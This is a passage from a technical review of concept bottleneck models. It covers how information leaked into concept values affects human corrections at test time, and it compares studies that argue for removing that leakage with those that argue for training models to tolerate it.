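On the birds, too, corrections helped the independent model more than the sequential and joint ones. Koh and colleagues suspected that using percentiles partly caused this. To test this, they trained another joint model with the same λ but gave its head probabilities, so that the oracle could write exact 0s and 1s. Corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that the sigmoid makes training harder by squashing the values.

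This fix removed the arbitrary percentiles and also weakened the task loss's effect on concept values near 0 or 1, which tends to reduce leakage. Either change could explain why the model responded better to corrections. The higher error without corrections fits both explanations, since a model with less leaked information would have less to base its decision on.

Most corrections on the bird dataset overwrite values that were already right. The joint model got 3.1% of the attributes wrong, or three to four of the 112 per image. Correcting any of the other 108 or so adds no missing fact, but it can still erase leaked information or give the head an unfamiliar value. Random corrections therefore bring a small benefit from fixing a few mistakes, along with many chances to do slight harm.

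Shin and colleagues reduced the number of wasted corrections by starting with the concepts whose probabilities were closest to 0.5. Halving the error on the birds took 12 corrections in this order, compared with 43 in random order. The same strategy may be risky in a leaky model. In the either-or example, it would correct the value 0.45 before the value 0.05, and the correction to 0.45 is the one that makes the decision wrong.

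The oracle can also supply false values. Shin and colleagues selected bird images on which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have made no difference. But the error kept rising as they edited more concepts, to more than seven times its original level. The cause was a common practice of writing 0 for any attribute of a body part that isn't visible in the picture. If a black tern's wings are hidden, the oracle sets "black wing" to 0, even though black terns have black wings. Koh and colleagues describe the same practice in their appendix. Such an intervention isn't a correction, because the value is false, and it can lower an intervention curve even if the model has no leakage.

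### Separating the act of replacement from the new information

Correcting a concept replaces the encoder's output with a standard value, and may also change the answer from wrong to right. Skirzyński and colleagues measured the effect of replacement alone by writing each model's own answers back into it. For example, if the encoder outputs 0.7, its answer is "present", so they set the concept to the standard value for "present". The answer stays the same, but any finer information in the old value is lost.

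Let A₀ be task accuracy before any edit, A_own the accuracy after writing in the model's own answers, and A_true the accuracy after writing in the true ones. The total effect of a correction is then the sum of two parts:

A_true − A₀ = (A_own − A₀) + (A_true − A_own)

The first part is the effect of replacement, and the second is the effect of using true answers instead of the model's own. Skirzyński and colleagues measured A_own − A₀ and A_true − A₀ on the same robots and concepts, so the second part follows by subtraction. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over corrections of up to one, up to three and all concepts. "Exact concepts" are those that determine a robot's type. "Listed concepts" are those that annotators might list after seeing a sample of robots, and they omit some foot shapes. The label-free CBM was trained on labels for the listed concepts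 from CLIP, a vision-language model.

| Model and concepts | Replacement alone | True answers instead of the model's own | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, exact concepts | 0.0 | +25.4 | +25.4 |
| Concept Embedding Model, exact concepts | −16.4 | +34.4 | +18.0 |
| ProbCBM, listed concepts | −17.7 | +11.0 | −6.7 |
| Label-free CBM, listed concepts labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −3.4 | −14.7 |

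The standard CBM lost nothing from replacement. The Concept Embedding Model lost 16 points from replacement but gained twice as much from the true answers, so corrections still helped. ProbCBM gained 11 points from the true answers, and corrections did harm only because it lost more than that from replacement. An intervention curve shows only the net effect, so a rising curve may include a considerable loss from replacement, and a falling curve doesn't prove that the head ignores true information.

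For the label-free CBM, true answers were slightly worse than the model's own. One likely reason is that its head learned from CLIP's version of each concept, which may not match the real body part. Of two other automated concept sets, one was written by a language model and the other was made of single words ranked by CLIP. In both, true answers lowered accuracy by as much as the model's own answers did, 7.8 points in one set and 5.2 in the other.

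Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models with automated concepts rely on leakage. Their test is strong evidence that replacement itself causes much of the damage, but it doesn't fully establish why. The label-free CBM uses the 5th and 95th percentiles, so replacement may also give its head values unlike those it was trained on. The model with values of 0.3 and 0.7 would fail this test too, although it has no leakage. Some of the lost information may also be legitimate uncertainty about the concepts. The researchers edited the concepts most likely to change the decision, which are often uncertain, and rounding 0.55 to "present" turns an uncertain estimate into a confident one that is often wrong.

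They found a similar contrast on real images. In Derm7pt, a collection of skin-lesion images with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, full correction raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on the clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. The label-free version fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two corrections, then recovered to 68.8% once every concept was corrected. On 25 bird species from CUB, full correction raised the accuracy of the CBM with human labels from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered the label-free model's from 84.8% to 44.5%. The bird figures come from a single training run, and the two models started so far apart that the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The partial recovery on Derm7pt suggests that erased information wasn't the only problem there. Correcting more concepts can't restore what earlier corrections deleted, but it can supply other true information and remove the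 mixture of exact and estimated values.

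## The case for removing leaked information

A radiologist who changes "no bone spur" to "bone spur" intends to change one fact. If the old value also encoded how narrow the joint space was, the edit deletes that information too, without the radiologist knowing. Many researchers conclude that a correction is meaningful only if the value it replaces encodes the concept and nothing else. In their view, designers should remove any other information or pass it to the head through a separate channel that the user knows about.

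Havasi and colleagues argued in 2022 that leaked information should be removed. Parisini and colleagues agree, and found that models with higher leakage scores tend to respond worse to corrections. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the position a basis in probability theory. Espinosa Zarlenga, who opposes removal, lists its supporters' other complaints about leakage: the concepts on the screen no longer fully explain the decision, and the head may learn spurious patterns that fail on new data. Havasi and colleagues add that a supervisor can't know whether a high value for "fur" indicates fur or encodes something else, such as "cat".

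### Why a correction needs a defined value

Correcting concept j to "present" poses a question: given this image and the fact that the concept is present, how likely is each decision? Let s_j be the encoder's value for the concept, here a logit, and s_rest its values for all the others. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* writes the answer as

p(ŷ | c_j = 1, x) = ∫∫ p(ŷ | s_j, s_rest) · p(s_j | c_j = 1) · p(s_rest | x) ds_j ds_rest

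The head supplies the first factor and the encoder the last. The middle factor is the distribution of values that go with a present concept, and ordinary training defines only the reverse, σ(s_j), the probability of the concept given the value. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(s_j | c_j = 1) = σ(s_j) · p(s_j) / p(c_j = 1)

This requires p(s_j), how common each value is across all images. Researchers usually skip this step and use the 95th percentile instead. Suppose half of all images have a logit of 2 and half have −2, and the resulting probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 are accurate. Then 88% of images with the concept have a logit of 2 and 12% have −2, a mixture that no single number describes.

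Anyone with the training set could address this problem by collecting the values of all the images that have the concept and drawing replacements from them. The harder problem is that the middle factor doesn't depend on the image x. Leaving x out is justified only if s_j carries no further information about the image once the true concept is known, or I(S_j; X | C_j) = 0. A leaky value violates this condition. A replacement drawn from another knee with a spur carries whatever it encoded about that knee's joint space. To preserve the leaked information, the replacement would have to depend on the image as well as on the true label.

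The paper's solution, the minimal CBM, adds a penalty on the squared distance between the encoder's value and a fixed target, 3 for a present concept and −3 for an absent one. The usual concept loss keeps falling as a logit grows, so it leaves the values spread out. The squared penalty is lowest at one point for each label, so it discourages this spread, which leakage depends on. A correction then sets the value to 3 or −3, the same targets used in training. The penalty therefore addresses both unfamiliar values and erased information, which makes it harder to tell which of the two explains its results.

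It cannot remove every difference between images with the same label. If the encoder can do no better than a 70% probability that a spur is present in one image, the value with the lowest expected penalty is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−3) = 1.2. For an image at 90%, that value is 2.4. The head therefore still receives the encoder's uncertainty, which may be informative about the task.

### How to compare intervention gains

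The evidence for removing leakage comes mostly from intervention curves, which are easy to misread. The starting point is the accuracy users get if they correct nothing. The initial slope matters most to someone with time for two or three corrections. The endpoint is the accuracy after correcting every concept, which few users will do.

Suppose two models both reach 80% accuracy after full correction. The leaky model starts at 75%, and the model with its leaked information removed starts at 65%. The second model gains 15 points from correction and the first only 5, yet the second is less accurate before correction and no more accurate after it. Such cases are likely in practice, because removing leakage tends to lower the starting accuracy when the concept set is incomplete.

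Single-number summaries can hide this. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use two. Let A_i be the accuracy after correcting i groups of concepts, out of n. The first summary is the average of A_1 to A_n. The second is the average change per step:

(1/n) · Σ (A_i − A_{i−1}) = (A_n − A_0) / n

The intermediate terms cancel, so this is the endpoint minus the start, divided by the number of steps. A dip halfway along the curve has no effect on it, and a low start raises it. The average accuracy has the opposite bias, since a high start raises it even if corrections achieve nothing. It is more useful when compared with the starting accuracy, because an average below the start means that corrections did harm on balance.

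Gains still help show whether a model responds to its concepts. But a user choosing between two models needs to know their actual accuracies after the number of corrections the user expects to make.

### Hard values and an open channel

Havasi and colleagues identified two reasons why hard models often predicted less accurately than soft ones. The concept set was incomplete, and the encoder predicted each concept separately.

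If every animal in a dataset has either fur or scales, an uncertain encoder might give each concept a probability of 0.5. Treating the concepts as independent then gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, including "both" and "neither". Half of the probability goes to impossible animals, which a hard model includes when it averages its decision over the combinations. A soft head can instead learn which label usually goes with the pair (0.5, 0.5). Havasi and colleagues gave hard models an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in sequence, using the image and the concepts already predicted. After it predicts fur, the probability of scales drops to zero.

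They tested this on CUB and on MIMIC-III hospital records of 17,289 patients, with a complete set of concepts for each. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts that the researchers had defined from the patients' vital signs. For example, "severe hypotension" adds 3 points to the score and "mild fever" adds 1.

Without corrections, the autoregressive model classified 81.7% of the birds correctly, against 82.7% for the best soft joint model. It predicted all 112 attributes correctly for 81.4% of the birds, compared with 47.9% for the soft joint model. On the hospital task it scored 48.5%, slightly above the 48.0% of the best soft models. When the oracle corrected groups of concepts, the sequential and joint soft models quickly lost accuracy, and they still made mistakes after full correction. The hard models improved, and the autoregressive model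 did best on both datasets. A low starting accuracy can't explain that result, because the autoregressive model began roughly level with the most accurate leaky models.

The bird comparison has other weaknesses. The soft models had a linear head and trained for 60 epochs (passes through the training data), while the hard models had a two-layer head and trained for 150 or 200. Koh and colleagues found that a linear head can by itself limit the benefit of corrections. The hospital comparison is fairer because both kinds of model had the same two-layer head.

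Even there, the hard models' heads learned from true concepts and the joint models' heads from estimates, so leakage was not the only difference. The soft model with independent training improved under correction, although its values should leak about as much as the sequential model's. Training the head on true concept labels may therefore be enough to prevent much of the damage, even if the leaked information stays in the values.

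The autoregressive encoder also lets one correction update several concepts, unlike a standard CBM. For example, setting "fur" to absent makes "scales" certain. Some of the autoregressive model's advantage may come from these extra updates rather than from the absence of leakage.

Havasi and colleagues handled incomplete concept sets by adding a residual channel of yes/no values, 20 for the hospital task and 100 for the birds. When they trained models on only some of the concept groups, the hard model with the channel was as accurate as a leaky joint model. They could average the channel out, using a small network that predicts its values from the labelled concepts alone, and accuracy then fell to that of a hard model without a channel. A user can therefore get the decisions with and without the channel and see how much of the accuracy comes from outside the concepts.

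Havasi and colleagues use this comparison to define a completeness score, I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X), the fraction of the available information about the task that the concepts contain. In Mahinpei and colleagues' toy task with an unlabelled third concept, the score is one half because the two labelled concepts provide half a bit and the input provides one bit. A score of 1 means that the image adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide, even if the concepts don't fully determine the label.

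Corrections still helped models with a channel, though Koh and colleagues had feared the channel might make them useless. On the hospital task, these models' intervention curves coincided with that of a hard model trained on all the concepts. On the bird task, correcting only one or two concept groups helped less, but the models soon caught up as more groups were corrected.

### Penalties on leakage

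More recent methods keep soft values and add a penalty during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* compares minimal CBMs with ordinary ones on photographs from CUB, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten everyday classes) and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2, 50 kinds of animal). Each model had only some of the available concepts, such as 20 of the 85 attributes in AwA2.

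Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary CBMs. Minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty responded best to corrections, particularly when some concepts remained uncorrected, and they clearly outperformed two designs with hard values. Their accuracy before correction was not especially low; with the weak penalty, it was 78.3% on CUB, compared with 77.6% for the ordinary CBM. On AwA2, where no model leaked much, all the models responded to corrections in nearly the same way.

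The AwA2 result is what one would expect if leakage causes the harm, but the leakage measurements on the other two datasets fit less well. The paper withholds some attributes and measures the share of uncertainty about them that the concept values remove beyond what the true concept labels remove. On CIFAR-10 this share was 18.5% for the ordinary CBM and about 18% for minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty. On CUB it was 3.8% for the ordinary CBM and 3.4% for the minimal CBM with a weak penalty, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The models that responded best to corrections therefore still leaked almost as much about the withheld attributes as the ordinary CBM did. The fixed targets of 3 and −3 may explain their advantage, because a correction no longer gives the head an unusual value. The penalty may also have reduced leakage between the labelled concepts, which this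 measure does not cover.

Galliamov and colleagues instead penalise the information about the image that the concept values contain, while training the model to keep what is relevant to the task. They corrected randomly chosen groups of concepts and report that their model's accuracy rose with every group. The accuracy of ordinary soft joint models dipped sharply midway through the corrections. Hard models started much lower and improved slowly at first, but became accurate once most of the concepts were correct.

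The AwA2 figures support this account. The ordinary soft joint model started at 87.6% and averaged 84.8% over the correction steps, so corrections did more harm than good. Two versions with the penalty started at 87.8% and 87.4% and averaged 91.5% and 92.2%. The starting figures were almost equal, so they don't explain the gap. This result differs from the AwA2 result for minimal CBMs, where the choice of method hardly mattered. The two studies used different selections of attributes and different image networks, so the effect of a penalty evidently depends on the setup.

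On CUB, accuracy in the correction test averaged 54.4% without the penalty and 65.6% and 64.6% with it. The reported starting accuracies were higher, at 70.8%, 72.7% and 72.6%. A curve that only rises can't average less than its starting value, so these numbers conflict with the steady rise that Galliamov and colleagues describe, unless the models in the correction test started with lower accuracy than those in the main results.

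Hard models don't always start low, either. In this study, a hard joint model started at 65.0% on CUB, below the soft one. In Havasi and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary hard model started at 79.5% and the soft joint model with λ = 1 at 75.4%, though the hard model had a larger head and trained for longer.

It is also unclear why the penalty works. In the soft joint model, the concept values contained more information about the image with the penalty than without it. Galliamov and colleagues argue that the ordinary model discards useful features, whereas theirs discards mainly noise. An impurity score, which compares how well the concept values and the true labels predict other concepts, fell from 4.7 to 2.0 on CUB. But the ordinary hard joint model scored 4.3, nearly as high as the soft one, and they report the mid-sequence dips only for soft joint models. Their method also adds random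 noise to the concept values during training, which might make the head more tolerant of unfamiliar values.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) tries to reduce task leakage directly. During training, its model, f-CBM, estimates how much information each concept value contains about the task label. It then applies a penalty that grows with the difference between that amount and the amount in the true concept. The paper tests corrections on models that use 195 concepts to sort news articles with photographs into sport, music, food and technology. Early in training, the distribution of values for "athletic performance" differed between food, music and technology articles, although the concept has little to do with any of them. By the end, the three distributions overlapped almost completely.

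They compared f-CBM with an independently trained model, a label-free CBM, and CT-CBM, which trains with a residual channel and then removes it. The leakage score is the excess information about the task divided by the uncertainty in the task label.

| Model | Accuracy before correction | Task leakage score | Effect of corrections on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 | Rises |
| Independent CBM | 97.3% | 0.027 | Rises, levels off, then dips slightly |
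| Label-free CBM | 98.1% | 0.388 | Hardly changes |
| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.377 | Falls |

Moreau and colleagues attribute CT-CBM's decline to the loss of leaked information. The two models with low leakage benefited more from correction, but the label-free model leaked as much as CT-CBM and did not lose accuracy. They attribute its flat curve to inaccurate concept values. All four models started out so accurate that none could gain more than 2.7 points. The "true" concept values were also based on other AI models' similarity scores, not human labels.

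f-CBM also has a different head. Instead of a plain weighted sum, it passes each concept value through a learned curve before adding the results. This change alone reduced task leakage by 30%, as one would expect if heads that are too simple encourage leakage. The correction test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the new head and how much from the penalty.

### The cost in accuracy

If the labelled concepts are not enough for the task, removing leakage takes away information that the head needs. The next table compares ordinary CBMs with minimal CBMs under the strongest penalty. "Leakage" is again the share of uncertainty about withheld attributes that the concept values remove. MPI3D and Shapes3D are datasets of pictures of simple objects.

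| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary CBM | Leakage, minimal CBM | Task accuracy, ordinary CBM | Task accuracy, minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In MPI3D, the task is to name an object's shape. The concepts are its colour and size, the camera height and the background colour. The researchers chose the pictures so that these concepts and the object's horizontal position together determine the shape, but left the position unlabelled. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to about 25%, close to the 24% achieved by the designs with hard values.

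*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that this loss "should not be viewed negatively", because the concepts are still as accurate as before and the decision relies less on other information. This is persuasive for MPI3D. Colour, size, camera height and background support an accuracy of about 25%, so an ordinary CBM that reaches 99.9% must get most of its answer from something else in the picture. A user could not tell from the four concepts why the model chose a particular shape, and correcting them changed performance very little. Such a task may not suit a concept-based model. The model's designers could label more concepts, or use an ordinary network without presenting the concepts as an explanation.

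The reply is weaker for photographs, where the concepts are useful but incomplete. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy there by 2.4 to 4.1 points, but it removed only part of the leakage, and hardly any on CIFAR-10. Full removal could lower accuracy further. The two designs with hard values reached only 62.3% and 68.9% on CIFAR-10, 5 to 11 points below the ordinary CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga also found on CUB that models with limited task leakage, such as independently trained ones, lost more accuracy as the number of training concepts fell. Users get the less accurate model on every image, including the many on which they correct nothing. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept sets are normal, that when concepts are missing, the remaining ones can't fully explain a model's decisions even without leakage, and that training for correction can make some leakage harmless.

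Partial removal may not be a safe compromise. On Shapes3D, the weak penalty reduced measured leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, but task accuracy stayed at 100%. Accuracy dropped to 32.2% only when leakage fell to 0.2%. A small amount of leaked information was enough for the head to keep making predictions that the concepts could not support.

An open residual channel can recover the accuracy without hiding its source, and the minimal CBM paper proposes one as future work. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, include an optional channel and regularise it so that the head still relies mainly on the concepts. They define leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor using only the true concepts. In the toy task with a 75% limit, a CBM that reaches 90% has 15 points of leakage. They consider the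 extra accuracy legitimate if it comes from an open channel.

This definition can miss leakage when the concept set is complete. The either-or model had half a bit of task leakage, but its 100% accuracy was no higher than the true concepts allow, so it would score zero. Removing leakage from such a model need not lower its accuracy if the encoder recognises the concepts reliably and the head can compute the answer from them.

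## The case for keeping leaked information and training for correction

Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite conclusion from the same loss of accuracy, and argues that if a model with too few concepts needs leaked information to decide well, designers should control the leakage instead of eliminating it, and train the model so that corrections still work. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a position paper at ICML 2026, supports this view with fairly simple experiments. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can ruin corrections, but disputes the claim that a leaky model must respond badly to them. The paper sets aside the worry about spurious patterns as a problem of neural networks in general.

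### Accuracy with too few concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that better concept sets can prevent the loss of accuracy. Labelling more concepts is expensive, and CBMs that use concepts generated by other AI models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, measured the loss by training the same models on full and reduced concept sets. The reduced sets contained a random 25% of the concepts for CUB and 10% for AwA2, the animal photograph dataset. The table gives task accuracy before any correction.

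| Model | CUB, all concepts | CUB, 25% | AwA2, all concepts | AwA2, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Standard CBM, joint training | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Concept Embedding Model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

The standard CBM lost 15 points on the birds and 11 on the animals, while the two designs with more room for extra information lost at most 2. Joint training lets a standard CBM leak too, so a model with no leakage would probably have lost more.

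### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that the encoder's output for concept i, Ĉ_i, splits into C̄_i, which a correction changes, and a residual R_i, which it leaves alone. In a hybrid CBM, C̄_i is the ordinary concept value, and the shared residual channel is R_i for every concept.

**Sufficiency** means that the residual parts together contain what the concepts miss:

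I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

**Localisation** means that whatever a concept reveals about the task is in the part that a correction changes:

I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

The subscript −i stands for all concepts except i. The right-hand side is what the true label of concept i adds to the other true labels. The left-hand side is what concept i's correctable part adds to everything else the head receives.

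Suppose there are four equally common bird species, one for each combination of black or pale wings and hooked or straight beak, and "black wing" is the only labelled concept. A head given only the true wing colour is right half the time. If the encoder recognises both features perfectly and stores the beak shape in the residual, the residual supplies the missing bit, so sufficiency holds. The wing value adds one bit to the residual, just as the true label would, so localisation also holds.

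If the residual instead contains the name of the species, sufficiency still holds, but the wing value adds no information. Localisation excludes this case, in which a head could predict the species from the residual alone and correcting the wing value would have no effect.

The "≈" in the second condition allows for cases where the two sides differ even though the residual looks ideal. In Mahinpei and colleagues' toy task, the answer is the majority of three quantities, two of them labelled, and the residual might hold exactly the unlabelled third. Each labelled concept then contributes 0.5 bits on the left-hand side but only 0.31 on the right, because a quantity provides more information about the majority once the others are known.

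Espinosa Zarlenga describes the two conditions as necessary but not enough for a model to be both accurate and responsive to corrections. They concern only the values the head receives, so a hybrid CBM can keep the wing and the beak apart and still have a head that gives the wing value almost no weight. Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, have since proved that corrections can do unlimited harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

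Localisation is also not necessary for a correction to work. Suppose the encoder always gets the beak right but the wing only 90% of the time, and stores a copy of its wing estimate in the residual beside the beak. The wing's concept value then adds no information beyond the residual, so localisation fails. A head that takes the wing from the concept value and the beak from the residual is right for 90% of birds before correction and for all of them afterwards. A head that takes both from the residual stays at 90%, so with this encoder, the head determines whether a correction works.

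### Training on corrected concepts

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective, the intervention loss. It is the task loss after every labelled concept has received its true value:

L_int = E[ L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ]

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output after full correction, and E is the average over the training data. In joint training, the total loss becomes L_Y + λ·L_C + λ_int·L_int, where λ_int weights the loss on corrected decisions. The extra term needs only one more pass through the head and lengthened one model's training by about 10%.

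The link to sufficiency takes three steps. After full correction, the head receives the true labels C and the residual R. If the head is flexible enough, the lowest cross-entropy it can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the task, H(Y | C, R). This can be rewritten as

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term on the right depends only on the data. Training can therefore reduce L_int only by increasing I(Y; R | C), which can't exceed I(Y; X | C) because the encoder computes R from the image. In the four-species example, L_int is at least one bit if the residual is empty and can fall to zero if the residual encodes the beak.

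The derivation assumes that some of the encoder's output remains after a full correction. None remains in a standard CBM, because each concept is a single number and the correction replaces it. L_int is then L_Y(f(c), y), the same loss that trains the head in independent training. This is why Espinosa Zarlenga describes independent training as the limit of L_int when λ_int grows without bound. The match holds only for the head, because L_int sends no gradient to a standard CBM's encoder, which still receives the ordinary task gradient in joint training.

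In one of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, which used only 9 of the 85 AwA2 concepts, standard joint CBMs trained with L_int were more accurate than independent ones before correction. But their accuracy fell at first as corrections overwrote the leaked information. Training for correction can't preserve information that a correction overwrites, so the proposal works best for models that store the extra information elsewhere.

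L_int simplifies earlier methods. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) penalises task errors before and after a sampled series of corrections, weighting the errors afterwards more heavily, and also trains the model to choose which concepts a person should correct. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* introduces a model called MixCEM with a stricter loss, the "prior error", which trains it to make the right decision from the true concept labels alone, with all image-specific information switched off. On ordinary test images, MixCEM responded to corrections about as well as the model from *Learning to Receive Help*, without the compute-intensive sampling.

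### How a concept embedding model keeps leaked content

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, designed a model in which a correction doesn't have to erase anything. From each image, the encoder of a Concept Embedding Model (CEM) computes two vectors per concept, c_i⁺ for "present" and c_i⁻ for "absent". It also computes a probability p_i that the concept is present, and the head receives a mixture:

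ĉ_i = p_i·c_i⁺ + (1 − p_i)·c_i⁻

Correcting the concept to "present" sets p_i to 1, so the head receives c_i⁺ alone. Since c_i⁺ also comes from the image, it can hold other information about the same bird.

For a bird with a hooked beak, suppose the two "black wing" vectors are (1, 0.8) for "present" and (−1, 0.8) for "absent", where the first number indicates the wing and the second the beak. (Real CEMs for birds use 16 numbers per vector.) If the encoder gives black wings a probability of 0.1, the head receives (−0.8, 0.8). After a correction to "present", it receives (1, 0.8), which still has the same second number for the beak.

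CEM vectors contain information about unlabelled concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained CEMs on 28 of the 112 bird concepts and used linear classifiers to predict the other 84 from the vectors. Average accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 91.8% for classifiers using a hybrid CBM's values. Both figures are inflated because most attributes are absent from most birds, but the gap suggests that the CEM stored more information. CEMs also tolerated a few deliberately false interventions without losing much accuracy. The researchers suggest that even the wrong vector contains useful information about the task.

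The architecture doesn't guarantee such a clear division between wing and beak. The task gradient that reaches c_i⁺ is multiplied by p_i. If the encoder wrongly outputs 0.1 for a black-winged bird, the correct vector gets a tenth of the gradient and the wrong one gets nine-tenths. Task training on that image therefore does little to shape the vector that a correction would select.

A training method called RandInt addresses this problem by correcting each concept with a fixed probability, usually 25%, at each training step. When a concept is corrected, the correct vector gets the whole task gradient for that concept, and the head trains on the corrected input. Corrections helped CEMs trained with RandInt much more than CEMs trained without it, though the RandInt models were slightly less accurate before any corrections.

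Espinosa Zarlenga regards RandInt as a loose approximation to L_int. With 22 concepts and a 25% chance of correcting each, RandInt corrects five or six in an average step, and all 22 about once in 18 trillion examples. It therefore trains the head on partial corrections, the kind users mostly make, while L_int trains it only on full ones.

RandInt did little for other designs. It slightly improved standard CBMs on the full set of bird concepts but made them respond worse to corrections on CelebA, a set of face photographs where the researchers labelled only six of the eight attributes that define the task. They argue that a random correction in a standard CBM acts like randomly deleting an input, so when the concepts are incomplete, the head may learn to rely less on any one of them.

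Switching vectors can still do some harm in itself, as the CEM's 16-point loss from replacement alone in Skirzyński and colleagues' robot experiment showed.

### Results with 22 bird concepts

For the main experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly chose 7 of CUB's 28 concept groups, which together contain 22 concepts. All the models used the same pretrained image network, and the oracle corrected concepts a whole group at a time. The comparison model was an independent CBM, whose head never learns to exploit leakage.

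Several leaky models responded to corrections about as well as the independent CBM or better. They included CEMs and ProbCBMs, both trained with random corrections, and hybrid CBMs with a small residual channel. Other leaky models did not improve when corrected, or got worse. These were joint CBMs that pass logits to the head, hybrid CBMs with 500 residual values, and CEMs trained without random corrections. The two kinds of CEM are the most useful comparison. They have the same architecture and the same room for leakage, so their training determined whether corrections helped.

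The incompleteness of the concept set also mattered. With all 112 concepts, each of these models improved under correction, although the CEM trained without random corrections improved only slightly. When the labelled concepts are enough for the task, a head is more likely to use them, even if it wasn't trained for correction.

Espinosa Zarlenga then added L_int to the models with poor intervention curves, choosing λ_int from 0, 1, 5 and 10 by the area under the curve on held-out data. All of them responded better to corrections, including the hybrid CBM with 500 residual values. Random corrections had not achieved this for hybrid models in 2022. L_int may have succeeded because it repeatedly gives the head a complete set of true concepts beside the residual values, so the head can learn how much weight to give each.

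| | Hybrid CBM, 500 residual values, with L_int | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy before correction | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Mean concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The hybrid model started almost 26 points ahead of the independent model, with nearly the same concept accuracy. After several corrections, it was also more accurate than the independent model was with every concept corrected. A higher starting point doesn't explain that. The comparison is strong evidence that a model can hold a lot of information from outside its concepts and still benefit from correction.

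It is weaker evidence for leakage as defined so far, which is extra information inside a concept's own value. Espinosa Zarlenga counts the residual channel as a form of leakage. Havasi and colleagues want leakage removed and recommend such a channel as the remedy, and Kalampalikis and colleagues consider the accuracy it adds legitimate. The two sides therefore disagree less about hybrid models than their general positions suggest. They disagree more about CEMs, where the extra information sits in vectors named after concepts.

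L_int may also make a model's concept estimates slightly worse before a user corrects any of them, which the 22-concept figures don't show. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid CBMs on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts. Mean task accuracy was 78.2% with L_int and 77.9% without it, but L_int raised the mean squared error of the concept values by about a tenth, from 0.141 to 0.156.

### Does simplicity produce localisation?

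The derivation above shows that L_int encourages sufficiency, but not that it produces localisation, because the derivation assumes that a correction leaves the true labels in one place and the residual in another. Optimising localisation directly is probably intractable when the vectors are long. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation might appear anyway because of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simpler of several solutions that fit the data equally well.

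A correction puts the true value of concept i in a known position in the head's input. If the head learns to read it there, the encoder only has to supply the other information the task requires. Storing concept i elsewhere as well would be redundant, so training should favour an encoder that keeps each concept in its own position and a head that reads it from there.

The first part of this argument follows from the loss, since a head can lower L_int by using the true values whenever they add information. The claim about extra work is a hypothesis. An image network that has to recognise birds probably represents wing colour already, and keeping it out of 500 unconstrained values might be harder than leaving it in. L_int doesn't penalise the residual for repeating what C contains, because I(Y; R | C) is the same either way.

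The improved curves have a simpler explanation that doesn't require localisation. In the example where the encoder misjudges 10% of wings, the head that reads the wing from the concept value makes no errors after correction, while the head that reads it from the residual is still wrong for 10% of birds. L_int favours the head that uses the correction, even though the residual contains a copy of the wing estimate.

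This incentive depends on the encoder making mistakes during training. If the encoder has memorised the training images, both heads are always right on them and L_int can't distinguish them. Espinosa Zarlenga faced this risk on SUN Attributes, a collection of scene photographs with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class. Training randomly switched off 75% of the residual values at a time to stop the residual channel from memorising the images and to push the head towards the concepts. The use of this measure suggests that simplicity alone may not reliably produce localisation.

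Espinosa Zarlenga cites indirect support from *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, a paper written with colleagues, in which MixCEM still responded well to corrections without any concept loss, although its concept AUC fell. But MixCEM's prior error trains it to decide correctly from the true labels with the residual switched off, so its head has to use those labels whether or not that is the simplest solution. The position paper's own test, an ordinary network trained with L_int and no concept loss, is a closer test of the hypothesis because the other values stay available.

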